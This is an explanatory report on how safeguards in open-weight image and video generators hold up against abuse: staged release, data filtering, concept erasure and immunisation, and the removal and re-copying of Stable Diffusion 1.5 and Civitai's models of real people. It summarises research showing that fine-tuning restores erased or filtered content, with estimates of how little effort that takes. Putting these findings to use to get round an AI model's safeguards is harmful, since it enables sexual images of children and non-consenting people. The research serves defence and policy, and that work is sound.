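In a staged release, a developer gives more people access, or fuller access, one step at a time, and continues only if the previous step raised no serious problem. This suits image generators because the developer can undo most of the steps, but not the publication of the weights.

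A cautious developer might proceed as follows.

1. Staff and hired testers try to make the model produce prohibited images.
2. A small group of outside users gets access through a hosted service. The developer logs their requests and corrects the filters.
3. The service opens to the public, which brings in people with more varied intentions.
4. Selected businesses or researchers receive the weights under contract.
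5. Anyone may download the weights.

At the second and third steps, the developer can still retrain the model, change the filters or withdraw the service, and users have no copy of the model. At the fourth step, the developer depends on its partners to keep the files secure. After the fifth, it can only release a better model and hope that people switch.

OpenAI took the early steps with DALL·E 2 but never published the weights, so it kept the ability to correct mistakes. FLUX 3.1, which Black Forest Labs hosts and licenses to businesses, is roughly at the third and fourth steps, whether or not the company intends to go further.

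Stable Diffusion also had a beta test before its public release in August 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that testers had checked whether the model could make sexual images of real people. A release stage is useful only if someone looks for the relevant problem and the developer is willing to delay the next stage if they find it.

Even a careful trial can miss risks from methods that appear later. The fine-tuning method DreamBooth came out in September 2022, weeks after people had begun downloading Stable Diffusion. If the model had still been only a hosted service, Stability AI could have decided whether to allow such fine-tuning, but because the weights had been released, anyone who had them could try it.

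Developers also learn little from a hosted trial about misuse that requires the weights. Users cannot remove the checker or train an adapter unless the operator lets them, so months of public use could go well even if the model is easy to retrain for abuse. Developers can learn more by having testers fine-tune the model before release, though the law limits what testers may try. Developers can also offer fine-tuning on their own service first. They would then see which photographs people upload, could refuse to train on them, and could learn which kinds of adapter people try to make before deciding whether to publish the weights.

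## Whether filtering and unlearning hold when a copy is retrained

The effects of data filtering and concept erasure remain in copies of a model, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, and many people do. A developer who relies on these safeguards needs to know how much work it takes to undo them.

Two studies from December 2025 reach nearly opposite conclusions about filtering training data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that removing children from the training data gives an open-weight model no protection against being used to make CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues call the removal of sexual images from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data a notable success.

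### Measuring difficulty as a game

Testing can't prove that a model will never draw something, because that would mean trying every prompt with every possible starting noise. Creţu and colleagues instead measure how hard it would be for a particular kind of abuser to get the model to draw it. They borrow a method from cryptography, where a system counts as secure if an attacker almost never wins a precisely defined game. Their game has four steps.

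1. The abuser retrains the model or leaves it as it is.
2. The abuser picks a prompt and some starting noise.
3. The model makes a picture.
4. Someone checks whether the picture shows what the abuser wanted. If it does, the abuser wins.

An abuser checking the results might accept any picture of the forbidden kind, or only a photorealistic one that resembles a particular person.

Solving the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-r)^n$, gives the number of tries $n$ that an abuser needs for an overall chance of at least $\alpha$, where $r$ is the chance of success on each try:

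$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

Creţu and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.95, which means counting the tries an abuser needs for at least a 95% chance of succeeding once or more. If each try has a 30% chance of success, the abuser needs nine, because the chance that every try fails is 5.8% after eight tries and 4.0% after nine. If each try has a one in a thousand chance, the abuser needs 2,995.

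The operator of a hosted service would probably notice thousands of such requests, but nobody monitors a private copy. A small current model on a gaming card can make a picture in nine seconds, so 2,995 pictures would take about seven and a half hours. Creţu and colleagues add that some offenders might be willing to wait days, because generating images may seem less risky to them than obtaining real abuse material.

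Retraining adds a cost at the start. If it takes time $t_1$, and making and checking one picture takes $t_2$, the whole effort is

$$t_1 + t_2\,n$$

A hosted model is safe if $n$ is enormous. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues want $t_1$ to be enormous too, close to the time needed to train a model from scratch, because retraining can bring $n$ back down. At present $t_1$ is usually less than an hour on a rented processor. Only one person has to do the retraining, because once they share the retrained model, everyone else's $t_1$ is the download time.

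### Finding the children in a dataset

To test a filter, Creţu and colleagues first needed a program that recognises children in web pictures. They compared more than 20 methods on about 12,000 hand-labelled images. Some methods read the caption, some estimated ages from faces and bodies, and some used an AI model that answers questions about a picture. The best results on the larger labelled set, 10,000 images of people, were as follows.

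| What the detector used | Child images caught | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The best detector flagged a picture if either the AI model or a match on a long list of words indicated a child. This gave it high recall but also many false alarms, as nearly two-thirds of the pictures it flagged showed no child. When the researchers ran it on a full collection, it discarded 27% of the images, although only about 7% showed children.

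Missing 6% of child images in a collection of billions leaves millions of them in place. More accurate methods can be impractically slow. For one collection of 34 million images, the most accurate combination would have taken almost 33 years to check the images one at a time. Creţu and colleagues used a faster one that caught 87.3% of the child images there and missed roughly 519,000.

### Models trained with and without children

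Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on two collections, one of 2.3 million varied web images and one of 34.3 million images containing faces. They trained one model on each full collection and another on its filtered version. They estimated that after filtering, children still appeared in roughly 0.6% of the smaller collection and 2% of the larger one. The models in each pair began with the same weights and saw their images in the same order. Given the same prompt and noise, they often produced almost the same picture, except that the model trained on filtered data showed an older person.

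The researchers could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with "wearing glasses" replacing "sexually explicit conduct". The filtered model had seen many people in glasses but few children, and it had to combine the two to succeed. Glasses are a useful substitute partly because, like nudity, they can affect whether a viewer takes the person for a child.

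The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the results. Each person rated 12 pictures, and five people on average rated each picture. They used a seven-point scale to rate how confident they were that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. A try counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

| Model | Tries needed, smaller collection | Tries needed, larger collection |
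|---|---|---|
| Filtered, with prompts written by people | 12 | 9 |
| Filtered, with prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on pictures of children | One more than without filtering | Same as without filtering |

Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, estimates that filtering adds up to about ten tries, which implies about two tries for an unfiltered model and up to about twelve for a filtered one. By the formula, two tries mean a success rate of at least 78% per try, and twelve mean about 23%. The filter cut the success rate by more than two-thirds, but an abuser would still need only a couple of minutes.

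Filtering had a larger effect on age. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked about seven years older, in their mid-teens on average instead of primary school age, though a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM. A picture of a child of any age counted as a success, so someone who wanted a picture of a young child would presumably have needed more than twelve tries.

Fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The researchers used ordinary pictures of children, which are much easier to get than abuse material, and did not need any of children wearing glasses. The generated children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered model, and raters were slightly less sure of what they saw, but the number of tries needed was almost the same as before filtering.

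Filtering made no detectable difference to how well the models could be taught to draw a particular child. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on photographs of three child actors who had become famous after the collections were put together, so the models had not already learned to draw them. Five members of the team rated the pictures, to avoid showing them to strangers, and found the children as recognisable with filtering as without it. With so few raters and children, they could have missed a small effect. But the result is expected, because the fine-tuning photographs supply what the filter removed.

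### When the filter misses nothing

To test whether a better detector would solve the problem, Creţu and colleagues needed a model that had certainly never been trained on images of a particular thing. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that came out in November 2022, a few months after the model they used, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

No prompt made the model draw Sprigatito, not even detailed descriptions of the creature. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model could draw it wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have given the model a hint, so the researchers scrambled the letters and tried again. The model learned to draw the creature under its new name but had trouble adding glasses until the researchers also retrained the part that reads the prompt. About 86 of every 100 pictures were then correct with either name.

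This test covered one creature and one model, and one researcher judged the pictures. Sprigatito also looks like a cat, and the model had seen many cats. That makes the test a fair comparison for a filter that removes images of children, since a model trained without them has still seen many adults. It is a weaker comparison for a filter that removes sexual images, because the remaining data may contain nothing so similar. But Kamachee and colleagues, who are much more favourable to filtering, also accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a model the missing content.

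In the Pokémon test, prompts alone never succeeded, so a perfect filter would still be worth having on a hosted service that does not let users retrain the model.

### What happened to mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removed the other things those pictures showed. When asked for a "mother", unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. The filtered models left out the babies, as intended, but the women they drew also looked older, by 12.5 years with the smaller collection and 8.8 with the larger one. With the larger collection, the pictures also looked more like paintings than photographs.

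The filtered model trained on the larger collection was also much worse at drawing a playground. That collection contained only pictures with faces, and most faces in playgrounds presumably belong to children, so the filter had removed most pictures of playgrounds. The smaller collection had many pictures without people, and its filtered model drew playgrounds about as well as before.

A standard measure of overall image quality detected almost none of this damage. Creţu and colleagues found it only by asking people about specific subjects, which suggests that a developer who checks only overall quality after filtering will miss similar damage. They then tried a filter with fewer false alarms. It corrected the age and style of women for the larger collection, but for the smaller one it led to fewer playgrounds and more painted mothers.

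### How far the experiment carries

The models were small by commercial standards and made images of only 256 by 256 pixels. These limits matter less because Creţu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, and the images only needed to show recognisable children. However, a larger model might combine concepts more easily, which would make filtering less effective.

The stand-in is a more serious limitation. Glasses are worn on the face, whereas an abuse image may show no face. Nobody knows whether a model can combine a child with sexual conduct as easily as with glasses. The researchers also had to guess what an offender would accept as a success. They suggest interviewing police officers who specialise in these crimes, since research with offenders is ethically difficult.

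They also tested only one of the two possible filters. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use the other, which removes sexual images and keeps images of children. The experiment supports a general warning about filters and retraining, but it does not measure how well the models that people download are protected. The best evidence on that is what people did with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### What people did with Stable Diffusion 2.0

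Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first public version, having used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained why in a chat message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." ("NSFW", or "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) Creţu and colleagues use the same reasoning.

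Three years later, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for pictures and models based on each version.

| On Civitai | Versions 1.x | Versions 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| Results for three searches for sexual images | More than 179,000 | 128 |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 |
| Sexual models for each other model | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The large gaps in the first two rows reflect how popular each version was for other subjects, as well as any success of filtering. The ratios imply about 75,700 other models based on 1.x and only about 930 based on 2.x. A filter for sexual images cannot directly explain why people made some 80 times fewer models of landscapes, cartoon characters and other subjects with the filtered version. The first row also understates the gap, because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results and one of the searches for 1.x reached that limit.

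If 2.x had attracted the same proportion of sexual models as 1.x, there would have been about 460 of them. There were 186, or 60% fewer. That is a sizeable reduction, but much smaller than the 99.5% fall in the total.

Users also disliked version 2.0 because its new text encoder recognized far fewer artists and celebrities. Prompts that had worked in version 1 stopped working, and many users wrongly believed that Stability AI had deleted artists from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues quote a forum user who called the new version "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". The model's reduced ability to depict celebrities may itself have reduced the number of sexual deepfakes, but that change came from the new encoder, not the filter.

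The 60% figure could also underestimate the effect of filtering. People who want sexual images are part of the community that builds tools and models, so if they stayed with version 1, others had a reason to stay too. According to another post, users abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual content. The filter may therefore have caused some of the general unpopularity, though nobody has measured how much.

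Another weakness of the search results is that they count lawful pornography, some of it drawn in a cartoon style. Kamachee and colleagues could hardly search for NCII itself, so they assume that a model's popularity for sexual content in general tracks its use for NCII. This assumption is plausible but unproven.

The figures also don't show that fewer people made sexual images. Version 1, which was unfiltered, was still available to anyone who disliked version 2.0. To learn whether filtering reduces the number, we would need to know what these people would have done if they could only get version 2.0. Some would probably have given up. Others would have retrained it, as Mostaque said they could, and The Decoder mentions a group that was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models.

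### A reported filter that did not help

Video generators rely on the same safeguards as image generators. Alibaba reported that, for its open-weight video generator Wan 2.x, it had scored all of the training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. Wan still became the leading open-weight model for sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular open-weight video models and measured each one's share of sexual and other content.

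| Where they searched | Wan's share of sexual content | Wan's share of other content |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | 40% | 16% |
| Models on Civitai and an archive of it | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

On Reddit, Wan was far more popular for sexual content than for anything else. On Civitai, it dominated every kind of video, so its overall popularity there is enough to explain its lead in sexual ones.

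Wan and Stable Diffusion 2.0 were both trained on filtered data but ended up at opposite extremes. Stability AI's filter may have been strict and Alibaba's lax. Or filtering may discourage misuse only when users have little other reason to want the model, in which case they will retrain a model as good as Wan whatever its developer removed. These explanations lead to very different advice for developers. Alibaba could help settle this by publishing its classifier, its threshold and the number of videos it removed, but it published none of these and did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked.

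Other developers disclosed just as little. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten video models for measures against sexual deepfakes.

| Measure | Models whose developers mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering the training data | 4 of 10 |
| Safety fine-tuning, unlearning or resistance to tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Tests for this kind of misuse | 1 of 10 |
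| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| A mention of NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

The most common measure was the licence, which does not change the weights. None of the developers reported testing whether their safeguards survived fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to the developers of all ten models and received one short reply, which said that the makers of CogVideoX had done some filtering and testing but did not say how much. Some developers may have done more than they reported, or reported it in a language other than English.

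### Concept erasure

Filtering has to happen before training, whereas concept erasure, also called unlearning, works on a finished model. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides erasure methods into three families. Some retrain the model to steer away from the concept, others weaken the connections through which words in the prompt influence the picture, and the rest calculate new values for some of the weights directly, without training.

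The steering approach is the easiest to follow. Let $\epsilon_0(c)$ be the noise that the original model predicts when the prompt names the concept, and $\epsilon_0(\varnothing)$ the noise that it predicts with no prompt at all. The difference between them is the push that the word gives to the picture. The developer trains the model to predict this instead:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \lambda\,\bigl[\epsilon_0(c)-\epsilon_0(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

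The minus sign reverses the push, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. After training, the word "gun" moves the picture away from guns.

This changes how the model responds to a word, but much of what it knew about guns may remain in the weights. As a result, a model can appear to have forgotten a concept when tested with one set of starting noise, then draw it again from the same prompt with different noise, as *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes. Ordinary users get new noise with every picture, so a developer who tests with fixed noise is estimating the game's $r$ from too few tries and can easily overestimate the protection.

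Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when nobody intends it to. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that suppressed content could return after training on harmless pictures. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) call the person responsible an "unintentional attacker". In their example, a developer erases nudity from a model, and someone else later trains it on classical sculpture or beach photographs. The model still makes attractive pictures, so its new owner has no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

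Alam and colleagues found that many current methods failed in this way, in several generations of Stable Diffusion and in FLUX. For most of the stronger methods, training an adapter did less damage than retraining the whole model, while the weaker methods failed in both cases. In models trained on filtered data, Friedrich and colleagues also saw unsafe output rise after fine-tuning on safe images.

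*Safety Alignment Backfires* suggests putting the protection in a separate adapter, removing it during fine-tuning and reattaching it afterwards. This could help a company that retrains models for its customers, but it would not stop an abuser, who would leave the adapter off.

### Erasure that resists retraining

More recent methods are designed to make the protection last. Li and colleagues looked for parts of the network that hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. They reasoned that later training tends to pull these parts back towards their original state, so a developer should leave them alone and store the erasure elsewhere. To test this, they erased guns from a model and then fine-tuned it on pictures of a dog. The table gives the rate at which guns came back in a plain test and in a harder one that searches for prompts likely to revive them.

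| Erasure method | Plain test, before and after | Harder test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, an older method | 2%, then 24% | 20%, then 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0%, then 14% | 10%, then 48% |
| ResAlign, built to withstand fine-tuning | 4%, then 8% | 36%, then 56% |
| SHACE, Li and colleagues' method | 0%, then 6% | 10%, then 16% |

SHACE lasted best in a comparison run by its own inventors, but their explanation for the result is less convincing. When they left 30 randomly chosen parts of the network untouched, or the 30 least stable ones, the rate in the plain test after fine-tuning was 4%, slightly better than with the stable parts. These choices did worse in the harder test, but mostly because they had started out worse. Leaving some parts untouched clearly helped, since the rate rose to 34% when they left none, but which parts they chose seems to have mattered much less.

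These tests also involve someone who retrains the model only to get pictures of a dog. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor similar ones can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on images of guns.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, address that deliberate attack. They call their approach immunisation, and it prepares a model to respond badly to harmful training. An earlier method of this kind, IMMA, did stop models from relearning a concept, but it also damaged their ability to draw and learn ordinary things. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training step. One uses safe pictures and the normal training rule, to preserve the model's general abilities. The other uses harmful pictures and minimises

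$$L = L_{\max} + \beta\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting noise badly on harmful pictures. The second pushes the signals inside the network towards random noise when it processes such a picture. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Abdalla and colleagues added the second term because a model can produce bad pictures of a subject while its inner layers still represent that subject well, and fine-tuning then only has to reconnect that representation to the output.

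Researchers tested ESD and GIFT by trying to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the content each method was meant to remove. With ESD, the model recovered Van Gogh's style within 100 training steps, about as easily as if the style had never been erased. With GIFT, it produced nothing in that style until about step 600, when it began to copy the training pictures, but it could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. For sexual images, the researchers checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The ESD model soon produced such images again, while the GIFT model still produced noise or failed pictures and could learn harmless subjects.

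This is the best result so far against deliberate retraining, and Kamachee and colleagues cite it as a reason for optimism. But 2,500 steps of retraining doesn't take long. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned for more steps in well under an hour, although the two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. Abdalla and colleagues show the sexual-content results mainly through sample pictures, protect against only one concept at a time, and say that a more sophisticated method might overcome the protection.

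GIFT also needs examples of what it protects against. Developers cannot lawfully use CSAM as examples, so they would have to immunise the model against sexual images in general. That concept is much broader than one painter's style and overlaps with harmless pictures of people, a case in which Abdalla and colleagues expect more damage to ordinary use.

### Determined abusers and total misuse

Although their conclusions differ, Creţu and colleagues and Kamachee and colleagues both accept that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, and both want developers to disclose their safeguards and test them against realistic attacks. Abdalla worked on both the Creţu study and GIFT, so the researchers who build these defences overlap with those who break them.

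They disagree about what a safeguard is for. Creţu and colleagues are concerned with people who already break the law, share techniques with one another and have time to wait. By their standard, a safeguard has to stop someone who really wants the picture, and having to try twelve times or retrain a model for an hour will not stop that person. Ana-Maria Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

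Kamachee and colleagues want to reduce the total amount of abuse, and they attribute much of it to people with less skill and patience, including teenagers. By their standard, a filter is worthwhile if it deters enough of these people, even if it never stops an expert.

The difference partly reflects the crimes they study. Creţu and colleagues write about CSAM, where a single picture is a serious offence and many offenders are highly motivated. Kamachee and colleagues write mostly about sexual deepfakes, which a schoolboy may make of a classmate on impulse. A filter could plausibly fail against CSAM offenders and still deter many people who would make sexual deepfakes.

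But the two groups are connected, because one expert's retrained copy can supply both. The total therefore depends partly on whether any expert retrains the model. Civitai had 186 sexual models based on Stable Diffusion 2.x, so the filter had not made retraining impossible. But few people retrained it while version 1, which needed much less work, was still easy to get.

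## Models that were removed and stayed available

In August 2024, the company behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most popular edition of version 1, removed it from the page where most people had found it. It was still easy to get from other pages, and people kept downloading it. Nine months later, Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models of real people, but volunteers had already begun copying them.

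### Who made Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, but several other organisations contributed to it, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. CompVis, a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, had worked with Runway on the earlier development. Stability AI provided the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset that researchers from various institutions put together and the nonprofit LAION curated. Stability AI and Hugging Face funded that work.

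The model had so many contributors that nobody was clearly responsible for it when it became a problem. Stability AI correctly stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5, but it had paid for the computing power to train it. Civitai, which hosted a copy, said it did not know what data the model had been trained on, although that information had been public for months.

### Abuse images in the training data

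In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse, reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make CSAM. Some had fine-tuned models on photographs of real abuse to produce new images of the same children.

At that time, photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM files in a sample of online communities dedicated to child abuse. When Thorn repeated the analysis, the share was still around 1%, but the proportion of generated images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%. Thorn does not give the size of either sample. Even 1% could be a large number of images, since hotlines receive millions of suspected files a year.

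The Stanford group then examined the training data. LAION-5B is an index of more than five billion web links to captioned images, and anyone training a model on it has to download the images themselves. In December 2023, the researchers reported more than 3,000 suspected instances of CSAM in the index, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

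That is fewer than one suspected image in a million. The researchers thought the images probably had some influence on what the model could produce, especially where the same picture appeared several times and reinforced the likeness of a particular victim. But they did not think the images necessarily added much to its ability to combine children with sexual content.

LAION's leadership had known this could happen. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had told a researcher in an online chat that the team had tried to remove such material, but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". After the Stanford report, LAION removed the dataset from its own site and Hugging Face.

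LAION re-released the dataset on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the dataset with lists of known abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. That is true of the links it removed, but the original dataset could have contained more abuse material, since matching against a list finds only what somebody has already catalogued.

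Developers can train new models on the cleaned dataset, but the cleanup did not change models already trained on the old one. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's improvements and called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Three accounts of one removal

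Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best known of those models, disappeared from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August. It had been the most popular image generator on the site, with more than six million downloads in a month. The people involved give different accounts of why it was removed.

David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner had been campaigning against the model, as they describe in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Thorn had advised them for several months and given them an early copy of its case study, so they knew which organisations had helped to build the model. They asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they hosted it, and Harris also wrote to Runway. A few days later the model was gone. Harris and Willner called this a "major triumph" and thought their questions had probably caused it.

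Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and suggested asking Runway. Earlier, its spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, did not answer directly when asked why the company hosted it. She said that Hugging Face did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a version of Stable Diffusion designed to suppress inappropriate images.

Runway did not reply to Harris and Willner, but in a statement to the press on the Friday it called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained".

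All three accounts are consistent with Runway having removed the model, but they disagree about why. Runway's explanation is believable, since the model was almost two years old and the company had moved on to video. But companies seldom retire the most popular product of its kind without some prompting. The timing fits both the campaign and LAION's announcement, which was bound to draw attention to models trained on the old data. Thorn thinks Runway probably acted because of the campaign but notes that nobody has confirmed this.

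Runway called the removal routine maintenance, which gave other sites no reason to remove the model too. If Runway had said that the model was unsafe, those sites would have had to explain why they still offered it.

### Where the model and the dataset survived

Civitai still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of derivative models when Harris and Willner checked. A Civitai spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn found no sign that GitHub, a code-sharing site, or any other site had removed the model either.

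This is hard to accept, because Thorn and Stanford had published such evidence more than a year earlier. Civitai had also signed the safety by design principles that April, and the accompanying paper advises companies to withhold models like this one.

The model was soon popular on Hugging Face again too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts its downloads there at more than three million a month, apparently around the start of 2025. Runway's page was gone, so these downloads presumably came from a copy that someone else had uploaded. Three million is about half the monthly figure from before the removal. The removal may explain some of the fall, but FLUX, a better model, came out in the same month as the removal and was also attracting users.

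Many people had good reasons to keep the old model. An adapter works only with the kind of model it was made for, so someone with a collection of adapters for version 1.5 couldn't use them after switching. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025, and at least 21 were for version 1.5. Total downloads favour older adapters, which have had longer to collect them, but the list still shows how much people had built on this model. Much of it was harmless, such as tools for sharper detail or for drawing in the style of Chinese ink painting.

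Harmful models also depended on it. Wang and colleagues collected models advertised for prohibited or restricted purposes up to May 2026. Of these, 4,812 were based on version 1 or 2 of Stable Diffusion, more than a fifth of those whose makers named a base model. Most of the 4,812 were probably based on version 1, since people made so few sexual models with the filtered version 2.0.

A copy of the dataset also remained online after LAION withdrew it. Thorn searched Hugging Face and found what appeared to be the original LAION-5B under another user's account, available to anyone who registered with an email address. After Thorn reported it, Hugging Face first told the user how to comply with its rules and then disabled access.

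Hugging Face may have found the dataset an easier case than the model. Storing a list of links to abuse images is plainly a problem, but the legal position of a model trained on those images is less certain. Diffusion models can memorise individual training pictures, and legal scholars disagree about whether this makes the weights a copy of the data. Thorn takes no position on that question, but argues that a model trained on CSAM has different weights from one trained without it, and that platforms should remove such models and their derivatives until somebody rebuilds them on clean data.

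### What more careful builders could have changed

Thorn campaigns for developers to clean their training data. Yet it thinks that even if the model's original builders had curated their data carefully and taken the other recommended precautions, the effect would probably have been limited unless the hobbyists who later fine-tuned the model had taken the same care.

The most popular generators in dark web communities dedicated to child abuse were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that somebody had trained further on adult sexual images, rather than the original model. Some offenders then added adapters trained on CSAM. People were already adding sexual material to a model that had learned from plenty of it, so they would presumably have done the same to a model trained on less of it.

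Thorn's judgement is credible partly because it weakens the case for Thorn's own programme, but it is a guess about what would have happened. If the builders had taken more care only with version 1.5, people could have gone back to earlier versions, much as they did when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out. The outcome might have been different if every early version had been filtered. Existing usage patterns cannot rule that out, because unfiltered models were available when people formed them.

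Thorn still calls the original builders' precautions crucial, though not sufficient. It also considers why others do not take them. Companies told Thorn that they did not know which models had been trained on CSAM and that they lacked the tools to detect CSAM in large collections. Companies also make money by hosting models and would have to pay to check them. Thorn had not spoken to hobbyists directly, but it observed that many doubted either that generated abuse images do harm or that the proposed measures work.

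One of its suggestions is that large institutions publish datasets they have already checked for CSAM and NCII, so that hobbyists do not need their own detection tools. Outsiders would audit the datasets first, a precaution that LAION's experience justifies. This could help a hobbyist who wants to act responsibly, but it would not stop someone who collects abuse images to train on them. Thorn accepts that voluntary measures will not be enough without legislation.

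### Models of real people on Civitai

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a single model that millions of people used, but Civitai's models of real people were mostly small adapters, each made to draw one person. Hawkins and his co-authors found that by the end of 2024, makers had tagged 34,439 of these models "celebrity", and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

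| Models tagged "celebrity" on Civitai | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 34,439 |
| Downloads | 14,908,183 |
| People who uploaded at least one | 2,804 |
| People who uploaded exactly one | 1,397 |
| Models from the most active uploader | 975 |
| New models in December 2024 | Almost 2,400 |

The tag is misleading because some of the people were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women.

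Wagner and Cetinic reached almost the same total by a different method. They counted the adapters that Civitai's records marked as models of real people, and in January 2025 they found 33,804, about 15% of all adapters on the site. They could identify 8,243 different people with some confidence, which means that many of them were the subject of several models. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes hosted generators, during the research, but this is unlikely to have affected the total because the two independent counts are so close.

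Of the "celebrity" models, only 77 were tagged "nude" and 4,998 were tagged "sexy". Neither count measures how many of the models people used for sexual images. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could generate them, so makers had a reason to be discreet and broke no rule if their sample pictures were not sexual.

The rule had little effect outside Civitai. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes online groups whose members downloaded a model of a person and a pornographic model from Civitai, then used them together on their own or rented computers. Their targets included people with no public profile.

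### The ban

Civitai's card payment processors had strong leverage over the site because users paid by card for memberships and for an on-site currency used to generate images.

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first made smaller concessions. In April 2025, it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped people from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The payment company cut it off anyway, and card payments were to stop on Friday 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

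On the same day, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. It said it had to do this to continue talks with new payment partners, and also mentioned the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against non-consensual sexual images that President Trump had recently signed. Wagner and Cetinic point out that Civitai presented the decision mainly as compliance and hardly as an ethical choice. Journalists had been reporting on the site's role in NCII since 2023. Their reports had not led to such a ban, though they may have helped alarm the payment companies.

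Paying the makers less would probably not have achieved much, because users' tips for "celebrity" models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model. The payment companies succeeded because they pressured the platform, which needed the money much more than the makers did.

Civitai deleted 50,000 or more models, well above the number counted in the winter, but people had been adding almost 2,400 a month. At that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May, and different ways of counting could explain the remaining difference.

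### Copies made before and after the deadline

People had started copying Civitai's models before the ban. Wang and colleagues found that copies of Civitai models that appeared on one archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first restrictions, made up almost half of the harmful models dated that month across the eight platforms they studied. Their figures cover harmful models of every kind, including those that produce pornography or copy cartoon characters.

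The jump on one day looks more like bulk copying by a few people than the migration Wang and colleagues describe. They suggest that the new policy influenced where developers put their models. But everything on the archive comes from other sites, and developers did not abandon Civitai, where the number of new harmful models barely changed (451 in April and 446 in May). The timing suggests that the restrictions prompted the copying but does not prove it.

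Civitai had said that people who had uploaded models of real people could retrieve them for a short time, but many of the models disappeared sooner than the volunteers expected. When Maiberg searched the site a few days after the announcement, the models were already gone, and a member of the archiving group wrote that "many thousands" could not be backed up. The quick removal limited how many models the volunteers could save, and they would have had even less time if Civitai had not first spent a month on smaller restrictions.

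The group had more than 100 members in late May and several hundred by July. They searched for surviving copies of the deleted models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using a program that transferred files in batches. 404 Media traced more than 5,000 of these models because Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of the deleted models with the digital fingerprint of each file.

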